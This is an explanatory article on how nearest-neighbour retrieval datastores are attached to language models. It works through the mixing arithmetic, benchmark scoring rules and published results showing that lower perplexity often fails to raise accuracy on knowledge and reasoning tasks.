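# When retrieval from an external datastore helps or hurts language-model accuracy on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks

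## How a nearest-neighbour datastore is attached to a language model

A pretrained language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Retrieval adds a second source, a datastore, which is a collection of text outside the weights that the system searches while it answers. The text might be Wikipedia, a news archive or a few thousand mathematics textbooks. Developers can extend or replace a datastore without retraining the model. They can also keep licensed or copyrighted text in the datastore and train the model only on text that raises no legal problem.

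A datastore can improve a language model's text prediction without making its answers more accurate. One design, the nearest-neighbour language model (kNN-LM), predicts text better than the same model without a datastore when the text resembles what the datastore holds. But Geng, Zhao and Rush (2025), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, found that it helped with tasks such as sentiment classification and mostly hurt on tasks that require reasoning. Both results are possible because of how a kNN-LM combines the model's predictions with those from the datastore.

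### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text, called the context, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model reads "So long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, the system chooses a token, adds it to the context and runs the model again. It may choose the most probable token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The system answers questions the same way, because answers tend to follow questions in the training text.

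A language model turns the context into a hidden vector, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, and uses it to compute probabilities for the next word. The kNN-LM also uses these vectors to find similar contexts. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Generalization Through Memorization*. They observe that any English speaker knows that "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" lead to the same next words, even a speaker who cannot name one of his novels. They hypothesised that language models are likewise better at recognising that two contexts are alike than at predicting what follows either one. If so, a system could find contexts similar to the current one in a large body of text and look up what came next in each.

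### Building and searching the datastore

The base model, meaning the pretrained model without a datastore, reads the corpus once. At each position, the system saves the hidden vector of the context so far as a key and the next token as its value. For example, if the corpus describes York as the "city at the confluence of the rivers Ouse and Foss", one entry's key is the vector for the text up to and including "rivers", and its value is "Ouse". The next entry's context also includes "Ouse", and its value is "and". A corpus of 100 million tokens therefore yields about 100 million entries. The model's weights do not change at any stage.

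A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, computes many intermediate vectors, any of which could serve as the key. Khandelwal and colleagues compared several from the last layer and got the best predictions using the input to that layer's feed-forward network.

To predict a token, the system computes the hidden vector of the current context in the same way and searches for the k keys closest to it, usually by squared Euclidean distance. The original experiments used k = 1,024. Comparing the vector with every key would take too long, so the search software groups the keys into clusters beforehand and looks only in the clusters nearest that vector. The search is therefore approximate and can miss a close neighbour.

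Each neighbour then adds weight to the token stored with it, and closer neighbours add more:

p_kNN(y | x) = [sum of exp(−dᵢ / t) over the neighbours whose stored token is y] ÷ [sum of exp(−dᵢ / t) over all k neighbours]

Here x is the current context, y is a candidate for the next token, dᵢ is the distance from the current hidden vector to the key of neighbour i, and t is a temperature. *kNN-Prompt* (Shi, Michael and colleagues, 2022) added the temperature, which was not in the original formula, to control how far the closest neighbours dominate. If the distances of two neighbours differ by 10, the nearer one has about 22,000 times the weight of the other at t = 1, about seven times at t = 5, and less than three times at t = 10. A high temperature therefore lets many mediocre matches outweigh one good match if the mediocre ones share a token. A token that none of the k neighbours has gets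 a datastore probability of exactly zero, even if it would be a sensible choice.

The last step mixes the two distributions:

p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

p_LM is the base model's probability for the token, p_kNN is the datastore's, and p is the probability that the combined system uses. The mixing weight λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the result that comes from the datastore. At λ = 0 the datastore has no effect. Researchers usually set λ by trying several values on held-out text. Khandelwal and colleagues found 0.25 best when the datastore held the model's own training text, and 0.65 best when a model trained on one kind of text had to predict another kind that only the datastore covered. In this basic form λ is the same for every token, so a set of excellent neighbours and a set of useless ones get equal influence. The system repeats the search and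 the mixing for each token it generates.

### A question about two rivers

Geng and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about Copsi, an eleventh-century earl of Northumbria. The model has to name the two rivers that meet in the town where Copsi went to live when he became earl. The answer depends on two facts, that Copsi went to York and that the Ouse and the Foss meet there. The prompt ends just before the first river's name, so the correct next token is "Ouse".

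The search finds a passage for each fact. It also finds a third passage, about Two Rivers Press, a publisher in the town of Reading, in which the next word is "founded". This passage is useless for the question, but its context looks similar, and the kNN-LM has no later step that could detect the difference. The useful passages cannot help much either, because the system retrieves only the one token that followed the matching context in each, and the base model never receives the passage itself.

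The base model is very unsure, giving "Ouse" 0.02 and "founded" 0.01. The datastore gives "Ouse" 0.04 and "founded" 0.15. After mixing, the two tokens have these probabilities:

"Ouse": 0.04λ + 0.02(1 − λ)

"founded": 0.15λ + 0.01(1 − λ)

The wrong token, "founded", has the higher mixed probability when 0.11λ is greater than 0.01(1 − λ), which means when λ exceeds 1/12, or about 0.083. The published illustration shows mixed probabilities of 0.03 and 0.08, which correspond to λ = 0.5. Only smaller values were tested in the experiments (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3), and either 0.1 or 0.2 was chosen depending on the model. "Founded" is still more probable at all three values, though at 0.1 the difference is only 0.024 to 0.022.

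### When the datastore changes the first choice

The same steps work for any pair of tokens. Let a be the base model's first choice and b a rival. Write m for the base model's lead, the amount by which it prefers a to b, and D for the datastore's lead in the other direction:

m = p_LM(a | x) − p_LM(b | x)

D = p_kNN(b | x) − p_kNN(a | x)

Subtracting the mixed probability of a from that of b leaves λD − (1 − λ)m. The rival therefore overtakes the first choice exactly when

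λD > (1 − λ)m, or equivalently m < D · λ / (1 − λ).

Retrieval changes the first choice only if some rival meets this condition. D is a difference between two probabilities, so it can never exceed 1. Retrieval therefore cannot change the first choice if the base model's lead is λ/(1 − λ) or more, even if every neighbour carries the same rival token.

| Mixing weight λ | Base-model lead must be below | "Ouse" after mixing | "founded" after mixing |
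|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.026 | 0.052 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.030 | 0.080 |

At λ = 0.1, the datastore cannot change the base model's first choice if that choice has a probability of 0.56, because no other token can have more than 0.44 and the lead is therefore at least 0.12. In practice the datastore can overturn only smaller leads, because neighbours seldom agree completely and a high temperature spreads the weight more evenly among them. In the York example D is only 0.11, so at λ = 0.1 the datastore can overturn a base-model lead of at most about 0.012.

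The condition does not depend on which token is correct. With a small mixing weight, the datastore can change the prediction only when the base model is nearly undecided, and there it can correct an error as easily as introduce one. For answers determined by a single token, the net effect on accuracy therefore depends on whether the neighbours favour the correct token more often than the base model does in these close cases.

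The condition also assumes that the system always takes the most probable token. If it samples tokens instead, retrieval changes how often each one appears, without a sharp threshold. In longer answers, one changed token alters the context for all later tokens, so the base model computes different hidden vectors and the search returns different neighbours. The rest of the answer can then diverge from the base model's own answer, even at positions where the base model would have strongly favoured one token.

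### Perplexity and accuracy

Researchers developed the kNN-LM to improve perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts held-out text. For a text of N tokens w₁ to w_N it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · sum of log p(wᵢ | the tokens before wᵢ) ).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Accuracy is the percentage of test questions that a system answers correctly.

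Perplexity and accuracy can disagree, with one improving while the other worsens, because any change in the probability of the correct token affects perplexity, but accuracy changes only when one answer overtakes another. In the York example, setting λ to 0.1 raises the probability of the correct token from 0.02 to 0.022, which improves perplexity on that token from 50 to about 45. However, the wrong token also becomes the most probable, so the system's first choice changes from right to wrong.

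The mixing formula also has a lopsided effect on perplexity. If the neighbours give no support to the correct token, its probability is multiplied by 1 − λ, a loss of one tenth at λ = 0.1, but gains have no comparable limit. Suppose the next token is a rare name to which the base model gives a probability of 0.001 and the datastore 0.5. The mixture gives it 0.051, about a fifty-fold increase. On the logarithmic scale that perplexity uses, this gain offsets the largest possible loss on 37 other tokens. When Khandelwal and colleagues examined by hand the places where the datastore helped most, they found mainly facts, names and near-copies of sentences in the training text. A benchmark question whose answer is a common word does not offer such a large gain.

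### How benchmarks score an answer

Evaluators can give a language model a multiple-choice question in two ways. They can list the options with letters in the prompt and check which letter the model gives the highest probability. Or they can leave the options out of the prompt, append each one in turn after the question, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such evaluations, explains that smaller base models need the second form because naming a letter is an unnatural task for a system that has only learned to continue text. Scores can differ widely between the two forms. Published results for Llama3-8B on the science questions of ARC-Challenge range from 60.2% with the options as continuations to 79.3% with letters, although the number of worked examples in the prompt also differed.

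A known flaw of the continuation method is that an option's probability reflects how common its wording is as well as how well it answers the question. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with "Whirlpool bath" as the correct option and "Puddle" among the wrong ones. A model may well put most of its probability on "Bathtub", a sensible answer that is not on the list, and very little on the rare phrase "Whirlpool bath". Longer options also tend to get lower probabilities, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A common remedy is to average the log-probability over the option's tokens or characters.

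Holtzman and colleagues proposed another, domain-conditional pointwise mutual information, or domain-conditional PMI:

score(option) = P(option | question) ÷ P(option | a short neutral prompt)

The evaluator divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt, and picks the option with the highest ratio. The neutral prompt, such as "? the answer is:", suits the type of task but contains nothing from the particular question. Dividing by the second probability removes the advantage of options that are likely whatever the question, and a rare phrase can score well if the question makes it much more likely.

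No single rule for scoring answer choices is best on every benchmark. With the largest GPT-3 model, Holtzman and colleagues measured 33.2% on the science questions of OpenBookQA with raw probability and 58.0% with domain-conditional PMI. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation of a passage, length-averaged probability gave 77.2% and domain-conditional PMI 53.5%. Gu and colleagues tested 15 newer models and found that a PMI correction was the best rule for all of them on OpenBookQA and for none on HellaSwag. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) still uses the correction selectively, applying it to ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, and normalises for length on several other benchmarks. These differences are large enough that a retrieval result means little unless the same study scored the base model in the same way.

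Geng and colleagues used domain-conditional PMI for their classification and multiple-choice tasks, so the condition on leads no longer applies directly. That condition compares the probabilities of two tokens, but PMI scoring compares each option's ratio of probability after the question to probability after a neutral prompt. Retrieval can change both parts of that ratio. Suppose the base model gives option A a probability of 0.02 after the question and 0.01 after the neutral prompt, a ratio of 2, and gives option B 0.0003 and 0.0002, a ratio of 1.5. The datastore gives B a probability of 0.001 after the question, but gives A zero there and both options zero after the neutral prompt. With λ = 0.1, A's ratio stays at 2 and B's rises to about 2.06, so the prediction changes. A datastore probability of 0.001 is enough because B's base probabilities are so low, whereas the single-token condition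 would require a datastore lead of nearly 0.18 for B to pass A.

The system mixes in the datastore at each token, so an option with more tokens can lose more of its probability. If the neighbours support none of its tokens, a five-token option keeps 0.9⁵, or 59%, of its probability at λ = 0.1, while a one-token option keeps 90%. Dividing by the neutral-prompt probability cancels this penalty only if the neighbours give the option equally little support under that prompt. A separate problem is that strings outside the list of options also compete for probability. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), this competition cannot change a prediction based on raw probabilities as long as the strings' total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

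Classification tasks need one more step. To classify a film review, the evaluator might add "It was" after the text and compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". But the neighbours often supply neither word. Shi and colleagues found that a label word received any datastore probability less than half the time. They therefore matched each label to a group of related words and added up the scores within each group, so that "silly" also counts towards the negative label. Geng and colleagues did the same wherever the task allowed.

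For questions without options, the model writes an answer and a program compares it with one or more reference answers. The two usual measures come from the reading benchmark *SQuAD* (2016), and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to a reference. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is twice the number of shared tokens divided by the total number of tokens in the answer and the reference. If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the answer is "monsoon trough", exact match gives 0 and F1 gives 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 4), or 0.67. If there are several references, the highest score counts. Geng and colleagues report F1 for tasks in which the model writes out its answer, so a datastore can lower those scores by leading the model to add or drop a word, even when a human reader would accept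 both versions.

Current evaluations still use both option probabilities and generated answers. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense benchmark in more than 100 languages, ranks the options by length-adjusted probability for base models. For instruction-tuned models, it searches the model's written response for the answer.

### Two other ways to use a datastore

A kNN-LM retrieves single tokens and adds them in after the base model has finished its computation, whereas retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) retrieves whole passages and places them in the prompt, where the model reads them together with the question. No mixing weight limits the passages' influence, so they can overturn even a confident first choice, which can correct an error or introduce one. The model can also, in principle, connect the passage that puts Copsi in York with the one that names York's rivers, which a kNN-LM cannot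 do. However, it has a longer prompt to process. A trained memory removes the need for a search. In *MLP Memory*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to predict, from the base model's hidden vector, the distribution that a nearest-neighbour search would have returned. They mix its output with the base model's using the kNN-LM formula, so the condition on leads also applies here, with the network's probabilities in place of p_kNN. They report that a kNN-LM datastore of 5 billion tokens takes up 40 terabytes, while a trained memory of the same text takes up 4 gigabytes and delivers its first token 5.6 times as fast as the kNN-LM and 2.5 times as fast as RAG with five documents. A trained memory is less flexible, because it needs further training to learn new text, whereas a developer can add a document to a kNN-LM or RAG system by extending the datastore.

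## Early evidence: lower perplexity and better text classification

The first kNN-LM experiments measured only text prediction. Khandelwal and colleagues used a transformer with 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a standard collection of about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. Their first datastore held the same collection, so it contained only text the model had already seen in training. Perplexity on held-out articles still fell from 18.65 to 16.12. A similar experiment on novels also lowered perplexity, though by less, which suggests that the effect is not limited to encyclopedia text.

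They then tested whether searching a text could replace training on it. They trained a model on 100 million Wikipedia tokens and gave it a datastore of about 3 billion. In another experiment, a model trained only on Wikipedia predicted text from books, using a datastore of books.

| Training text | Datastore | Test text | Perplexity without datastore | Perplexity with datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
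| WikiText-103 | The same text | Wikipedia | 18.65 | 16.12 |
| Books | The same text | Books | 11.89 | 10.89 |
| Wikipedia, 100 million tokens | Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | Wikipedia | 19.59 | 13.73 |
| Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | Books | Books | 34.84 | 20.47 |

A model trained on all 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, without a datastore, reached a perplexity of 15.17. The model that trained on a thirtieth of the text and searched the rest did better, at 13.73. A datastore of 1.6 billion tokens was enough to beat 15.17, and perplexity was still falling at 3 billion. On books, the datastore lowered the Wikipedia model's perplexity from 34.84 to 20.47, but a model trained on books reached 11.89. On a logarithmic scale, the datastore closed about half the gap between the two models.

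These results raised the hope that a datastore could replace training data. A fairly small model would learn to recognise similar contexts, and a large searchable collection would supply what usually follows them. The comparison between 13.73 and 15.17 is somewhat biased towards the datastore, though. The network trained on 3 billion tokens was no larger than the one trained on 100 million, and its 247 million parameters may be too few to learn from all that text, whereas the datastore gains an entry with every token.

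### From predicting text to labelling it

In 2022 Shi and colleagues tested whether the gains carried over to nine classification tasks, including identifying the topic of a news story, the sentiment of a review and whether one sentence implies another. They used GPT-2 large as the base model, with a datastore of 465 million tokens from Wikipedia, news, product reviews and film reviews. With a mixing weight of 0.3 and no worked examples in the prompt, the plain kNN-LM raised average accuracy from 56.2% to 56.6%.

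The gain was small partly because the neighbours so often lacked the label words. When the neighbours include no label words, mixing multiplies every label's probability by 0.7 and leaves the order unchanged. Shi and colleagues built the word groups described earlier, which they call fuzzy verbalizers, by adding to each label word its five closest matches in a published set of word vectors and its synonyms from ConceptNet, a database of relations between words. These groups raised the share of cases in which a label received any datastore probability from 45.8% to 78%.

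One example is a news story about whether a shortage of games could delay the launch of Sony's PSP console. The base model labelled it "sports". The retrieved contexts included one about Sony and the Dreamcast, another games console, and the tokens that followed these contexts included "hardware" and "software". The full system correctly chose "technology".

Word groups combined with domain-conditional PMI brought average accuracy to 69.6%, or 13.4 points above the base model. Most of that gain has nothing to do with retrieval, because both scoring changes also help a model that has no datastore:

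| Scoring method | Base model | With datastore | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability of the label word | 56.2% | 56.6% | +0.4 |
| Word groups | 63.4% | 66.5% | +3.1 |
| Domain-conditional PMI | 65.0% | 64.2% | −0.8 |
| Word groups and PMI | 67.1% | 69.6% | +2.5 |

The datastore itself therefore raised accuracy by 2.5 points under the best scoring method, but lowered it with PMI alone. The full system's advantage over the plain base model also shrank when the prompt contained four worked examples. On the three tasks that Shi and colleagues tested this way, the advantage was 1.0, 0.4 and 1.2 points, no larger than the variation in scores between sets of examples.

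Shi and colleagues tested more directly whether a datastore could replace training by comparing a datastore of text from the task's own domain with GPT-2 trained further on that text. The datastore scored 84.3% on customer reviews and 78.2% on film reviews, against 84.1% and 77.8% for further training. On detecting partisan news, it scored slightly lower, at 60.0% against 61.1%. However, the paper reports the same three datastore scores for the mixed collection, so it is unclear which datastore produced them.

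### Keeping legally risky text out of the weights

Deleting a document from a datastore is much easier than removing its influence from a trained network. For this reason, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model only on public-domain text and permissively licensed software sources, and kept copyrighted or private text in datastores. More than half of the training text was code and another quarter was legal documents, so the base model predicted news, e-mails and product reviews poorly.

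Min and colleagues compared their model with Pythia, a public model of similar size whose training text included much copyrighted material. Their model's average perplexity over eight kinds of text fell from 19.0 to 12.0 with a kNN-LM datastore, close to Pythia's 11.3. Putting the most similar passage in the prompt instead lowered it only to 16.9. They attributed the difference between the two methods to the base model, which performs poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Its hidden vectors were still useful for finding similar contexts even where its predictions were poor.

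The average doesn't show how much perplexity varied between kinds of text. With its datastore, the system easily beat Pythia on news (8.0 against 12.0) and clinical notes (6.6 against 13.1), but it was still well behind on Wikipedia (14.5 against 9.1) and a large collection of books (17.4 against 12.6). The comparison also favored the system, because each kind of test text had its own datastore of up to about a billion tokens from the same source, while Pythia had none. Pythia also improves when it has a datastore.

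To test deletion, Min and colleagues measured perplexity on each of the seven Harry Potter novels, first with the other six in the datastore and then with none of them. The average was 12.9 with the other novels and 16.5 without them, close to the base model's 17.4, so deleting the books removed most of their benefit. The legal question remains open because the system can still copy passages from its datastore, and Min and colleagues accept that a developer may need permission to put a work there at all. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), a later project with several of the same authors, pursued the same aim without a datastore. Each data owner trains a separate module of the network on its own text, and a developer can leave that module out when the model runs.

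Min and colleagues also tested ten classification tasks. Average accuracy rose from 57.0% without retrieval to 71.1% with it, about the same as Pythia's 70.8%. This gain is much larger than the 2.5 points in the GPT-2 experiments, but several things changed at once. The kNN-LM used word groups, which Min and colleagues don't mention when describing how they scored the base model. They also used validation data to choose the datastore, number of neighbours, temperature and mixing weight separately for each task. For five of the six sentiment tasks, they chose a datastore of film or product reviews and a mixing weight of 0.9. Their printed formula applies this weight to the base model, but in text prediction the weight was highest where the datastore helped most, so it is probably the datastore's share. If so, the neighbours largely determined the label, and the base model was used mainly to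 find them.

Sentiment tasks suit this method because reviews with a similar tone tend to continue with similar words. With word groups, the neighbours only need to lean towards praise or complaint. Results on the other tasks were weaker. The datastore lowered accuracy on only one of the ten tasks, deciding whether one sentence implies another, and the drop from 56.0% to 55.2% is small enough that it could be chance.

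### Why does the datastore lower perplexity?

It is easy to see why a datastore of new text would help a language model, but harder to explain why searching the model's own training text should help. Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether the datastore simply gives the system a better memory of that text. They trained a second network until it could predict its training text perfectly, then mixed its predictions with those of the base model. This improved validation perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the datastore.

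In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) examined the components of the kNN-LM one by one. Adding a datastore lowered their base model's perplexity on WikiText-103 from 21.75 to 19.17, and they found three factors that contributed to this improvement.

The largest part of the kNN-LM's gain came from using two different hidden vectors. A transformer normally predicts the next token from the output of its last feed-forward network, whereas the datastore's keys are the vectors that enter that network. Xu and colleagues removed the datastore and trained a second, ordinary output layer on those earlier vectors. Averaging its predictions with the base model's brought perplexity to 20.35. They estimate that this recovers about 55% of the kNN-LM's gain without any search, using an output layer about 5,000 times smaller than the datastore.

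The second factor was the inaccuracy of the search. Exact search with exact distances gave a perplexity of 19.74, worse than the 19.17 from approximate search by about 2.6% of the base model's perplexity. Xu and colleagues suggest that small errors stop the system from relying too heavily on particular training passages. The evidence on distances is mixed, because Khandelwal and colleagues got better results with precise distances than with compressed ones, and so did Xu and colleagues once they had tuned the temperature for the full datastore. The benefit of inaccuracy is therefore better supported for the choice of neighbours than for the distances to them.

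Temperature was the third factor. In some settings the best value improved perplexity by as much as 3.7% over the default of 1.

Combining any two good predictors tends to help. Xu and colleagues found that combining the base model with a second copy, trained from a different random start, lowered perplexity to 18.94, slightly better than adding the datastore did. Adding a datastore to a group of several models still improved the result, so the datastore is not redundant. But a fall of two or three points in perplexity does not prove that the system has gained knowledge.

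The benefit also shrank as the base model improved. Xu and colleagues added a WikiText-103 datastore to four versions of GPT-2. Perplexity fell from 18.25 to 14.84 (19%) for the version with 82 million parameters, and from 10.56 to 9.76 (8%) for the one with 774 million.

### The softmax bottleneck and other explanations

Xu and colleagues also considered the softmax bottleneck, a limit in the model's last layer. This layer has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. It multiplies each of these vectors with the hidden vector to produce a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In their model, about 33,000 scores all depended on a hidden vector of 1,024 numbers. The scores therefore cannot vary independently, and the layer cannot produce some probability distributions, whatever the hidden vector. A datastore has many keys for each token and does not have this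 limit, so it might supply distributions that the base model cannot express.

Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, tested whether a bottleneck in the last layer explains the kNN-LM's lower perplexity. They kept the last layer fixed and, for each context, searched for the hidden vector that would make it match the kNN-LM's probabilities as closely as possible. With these vectors, perplexity fell from the base model's 20.13 to 16.76, slightly below the kNN-LM's 16.92. The last layer can therefore express the better predictions, so the bottleneck does not explain the gain. The base model misses these predictions because its earlier layers do not produce the hidden vectors they require.

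Chiang and colleagues offer what they call over-specification as a partial explanation for that failure. Training text often surrounds a fact with irrelevant details, and a model may learn the fact only in combination with them. To test this, they invented 500 villagers and trained GPT-2 XL on sentences of the form "[villager], who [detail], is the parent of [child]". They left out the detail, such as a birthplace or former employer, at test time. The model gave the correct children much lower probabilities than an ideal learner would. Adding a datastore of the training sentences helped somewhat, lowering perplexity from 19.66 to 17.69.

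A small network trained to predict the datastore's values from its keys did far better than the datastore on the villagers, at 10.76. On WikiText the datastore did better, at 16.92 compared with 18.68 for the network. Over-specification therefore explains at most part of the benefit, and Chiang and colleagues say the reason is still not fully clear.

Text repeated between the datastore and the test set accounts for most of the gain on WikiText-103, which is drawn from Wikipedia. In *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022) removed from the datastore every passage that shared a run of eight or more words with the test text, along with the words around it. Perplexity rose from 16.12 to 18.05, compared with 18.65 without retrieval, so less than a quarter of the original improvement remained. On a collection of older books, where long phrases recur less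 often, the same filter left about 85% of the improvement, which shows that a datastore can also help without near-copies of the test text.

A near-copy in the datastore can greatly raise the probability of the correct next word. In one example, a test sentence about Anzac Day describes thousands of people gathering at memorials "to honour" the dead, and the training text contains almost the same sentence. The base model gave "honour" a probability of 0.025, and the datastore gave it 0.995. With a weight of 0.25 on the datastore, the combined probability is 0.27, more than ten times the base model's.

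### Why accuracy need not rise

As in the earlier example of a rare name, one large gain can offset small losses on many other tokens. The same arithmetic, in nats (natural-log units), gives the share of tokens on which a datastore must help before perplexity falls.

Take the same probabilities for the correct token, 0.001 from the base model and 0.5 from the datastore, but a mixing weight of 0.2. The mixture is

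0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.1008,

a gain of ln(0.1008 / 0.001), or about 4.61 nats. Yet the token need not become the first choice. If the base model gives some other token 0.4, that token still has at least 0.32 after mixing. A complete miss, the largest possible loss, costs only 0.22 nats.

Let h be the share of tokens with the large gain, and suppose that all the others suffer the maximum loss. The gains and losses balance when

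4.61h = 0.22(1 − h),

which gives h ≈ 0.046. The datastore therefore needs to help on only about 5% of tokens to break even, even if it is useless on the other 95%. If it helps on 7.6% of them, perplexity falls by about 13.5%, roughly the size of the drop from 18.65 to 16.12. None of those gains has to correct a single first choice.

Accuracy can fall while perplexity improves, because a retrieval miss can overturn a correct first choice that had only a small lead. If this happens at 20 positions in a 1,000-token text, next-token accuracy drops by two percentage points. These errors add no separate penalty to perplexity, because each one raises the loss by at most the 0.22 nats already counted for a miss.

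These numbers show what is possible, but actual gains may not fall on tokens that the base model considers very unlikely. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) found that a kNN-LM predicts low-frequency tokens worse, contrary to the early view that rare words benefit most. Lower perplexity also may not raise benchmark accuracy, because benchmarks score only the few tokens in an answer, whereas perplexity averages over every token in a text. Geng and colleagues later observed this mismatch between perplexity and reasoning accuracy in models with seven to eight billion parameters.

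## Benchmark scores with a news-and-Wikipedia datastore and a mathematics datastore

The GPT-2 experiments did not show whether a datastore would still help a stronger base model, or whether it would help with questions that require knowledge or reasoning. To test both, Geng and colleagues reran the nine classification tasks that Shi and colleagues had used and added eleven benchmarks of knowledge, commonsense, mathematics and logic. Their base models were Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which each have about ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 large.

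With a datastore, scores fell slightly on most of the eleven harder benchmarks. Classification scores rose slightly more often than they fell, but only when the datastore held news, Wikipedia and reviews. The losses were more consistent than the gains, though few of the changes were large enough to rule out chance.

### What the two datastores contained

Geng and colleagues call their larger datastore "Wiki", but nearly three quarters of it is news. They followed the recipe of Shi and colleagues and combined the same four sources:

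| Source | Tokens | Share of the datastore |
|---|---|---|
| News articles (CC-NEWS) | 443 million | 73% |
| Wikipedia (WikiText-103) | 140 million | 23% |
| Amazon product reviews | 18 million | 3% |
| IMDB film reviews | 8 million | 1% |

The Wikipedia part is also a small selection. WikiText-103, introduced in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016), contains text only from articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured", with 28,475 articles in the training portion. It leaves out sections made up mainly of lists and replaces formulas with a placeholder. According to *Retro-li* (2024), about 0.5% of Wikipedia articles are Good and 0.09% are Featured. The datastore therefore lacks more than 99% of Wikipedia's articles, although the ones it has are longer and better than most.

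The second datastore, "Math", holds 200 million tokens from 3,940 mathematics textbooks. Geng and colleagues built it because they expected ordinary text to help little with mathematical reasoning. The books come from a collection that Wang, Li and colleagues assembled for training language models (*MathPile*, 2023). Wang and colleagues gathered 38 school textbooks, 369 college textbooks, 467 sets of lecture notes and 3,889 synthetic textbooks written by a language model. After they removed duplicates, 3,979 documents remained, so at least 78% were synthetic. The synthetic share of tokens may be lower, because real textbooks can be very long.

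Wang and colleagues also searched their collection for questions from several benchmarks. They found none from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Geng and colleagues used, and deleted the few exact matches with other benchmarks. Verbatim copies of the test questions are therefore unlikely to explain any gain on GSM8K.

Each base model needed its own version of both datastores, because the keys are hidden vectors and one model's vectors cannot be compared with another's. Each key had 4,096 dimensions, so at two bytes per number, the Wiki datastore's 610 million keys would fill about 5 terabytes. Geng and colleagues list its size as 44 gigabytes. The index must therefore have compressed the keys heavily, which makes the distances between them approximate.

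### Settings chosen for perplexity

For each model and datastore, Geng and colleagues tried mixing weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, either 1,600 or 2,048 neighbours, and temperatures of 1, 3, 5 and 10. They kept the combination that gave the lowest perplexity on text of the same kind as the datastore and used it for every task, without tuning it for the benchmarks.

| Model | Datastore | Mixing weight λ | Neighbours | Temperature |
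|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Wiki | 0.2 | 2,048 | 5 |
| Llama-2 | Math | 0.2 | 1,600 | 3 |
| Llama-3 | Wiki | 0.1 | 2,048 | 5 |
| Llama-3 | Math | 0.1 | 2,048 | 3 |
| Mistral | Wiki | 0.1 | 2,048 | 10 |
| Mistral | Math | 0.1 | 2,048 | 10 |

This procedure suits their question of whether a setup that improves perplexity also improves task scores, but it does not show the best score a kNN-LM could reach on each task. Min and colleagues, by contrast, had chosen their settings separately for each task.

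For Llama-3 and Mistral, the best mixing weight was the smallest one tested, and for Mistral the best temperature was also the highest one tested. A smaller contribution from the datastore might have lowered their perplexity further. With these settings, the datastore is also less able to change the model's first choice than with the weight of 0.2 used for Llama-2, especially for Mistral because of its high temperature.

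### Perplexity fell only when the datastore matched the text

Geng and colleagues measured perplexity per word, because the three models divide text into tokens differently.

| Model | Test text | No datastore | Wiki datastore | Math datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Wikipedia | 10.63 | 9.74 | 11.33 |
| Llama-3 | Wikipedia | 9.70 | 9.32 | 10.37 |
| Mistral | Wikipedia | 9.72 | 9.29 | 10.49 |
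| Llama-2 | Mathematics textbooks | 7.90 | 8.75 | 7.23 |
| Llama-3 | Mathematics textbooks | 5.36 | 6.03 | 5.22 |
| Mistral | Mathematics textbooks | 5.64 | 6.41 | 5.59 |

In all six cases, the matching datastore lowered perplexity and the other datastore raised it. The gains were largest for Llama-2, the weakest of the three models at predicting both kinds of text. On mathematics, the Math datastore lowered perplexity by 8.5% for Llama-2, 2.6% for Llama-3 and 0.9% for Mistral. On Wikipedia text, the Wiki datastore lowered it by 8.4%, 3.9% and 4.4% respectively. Xu and colleagues had seen the same trend among versions of GPT-2.

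The losses from the wrong datastore did not shrink in the same way. The Wiki datastore raised perplexity on mathematics by 11% for Llama-2, 13% for Llama-3 and 14% for Mistral, even though its mixing weight was half as large for Llama-3 and Mistral as for Llama-2. For these two models, the loss from the wrong datastore was larger than the gain from the right one. A system with a fixed mixing weight cannot avoid that loss when the subject changes.

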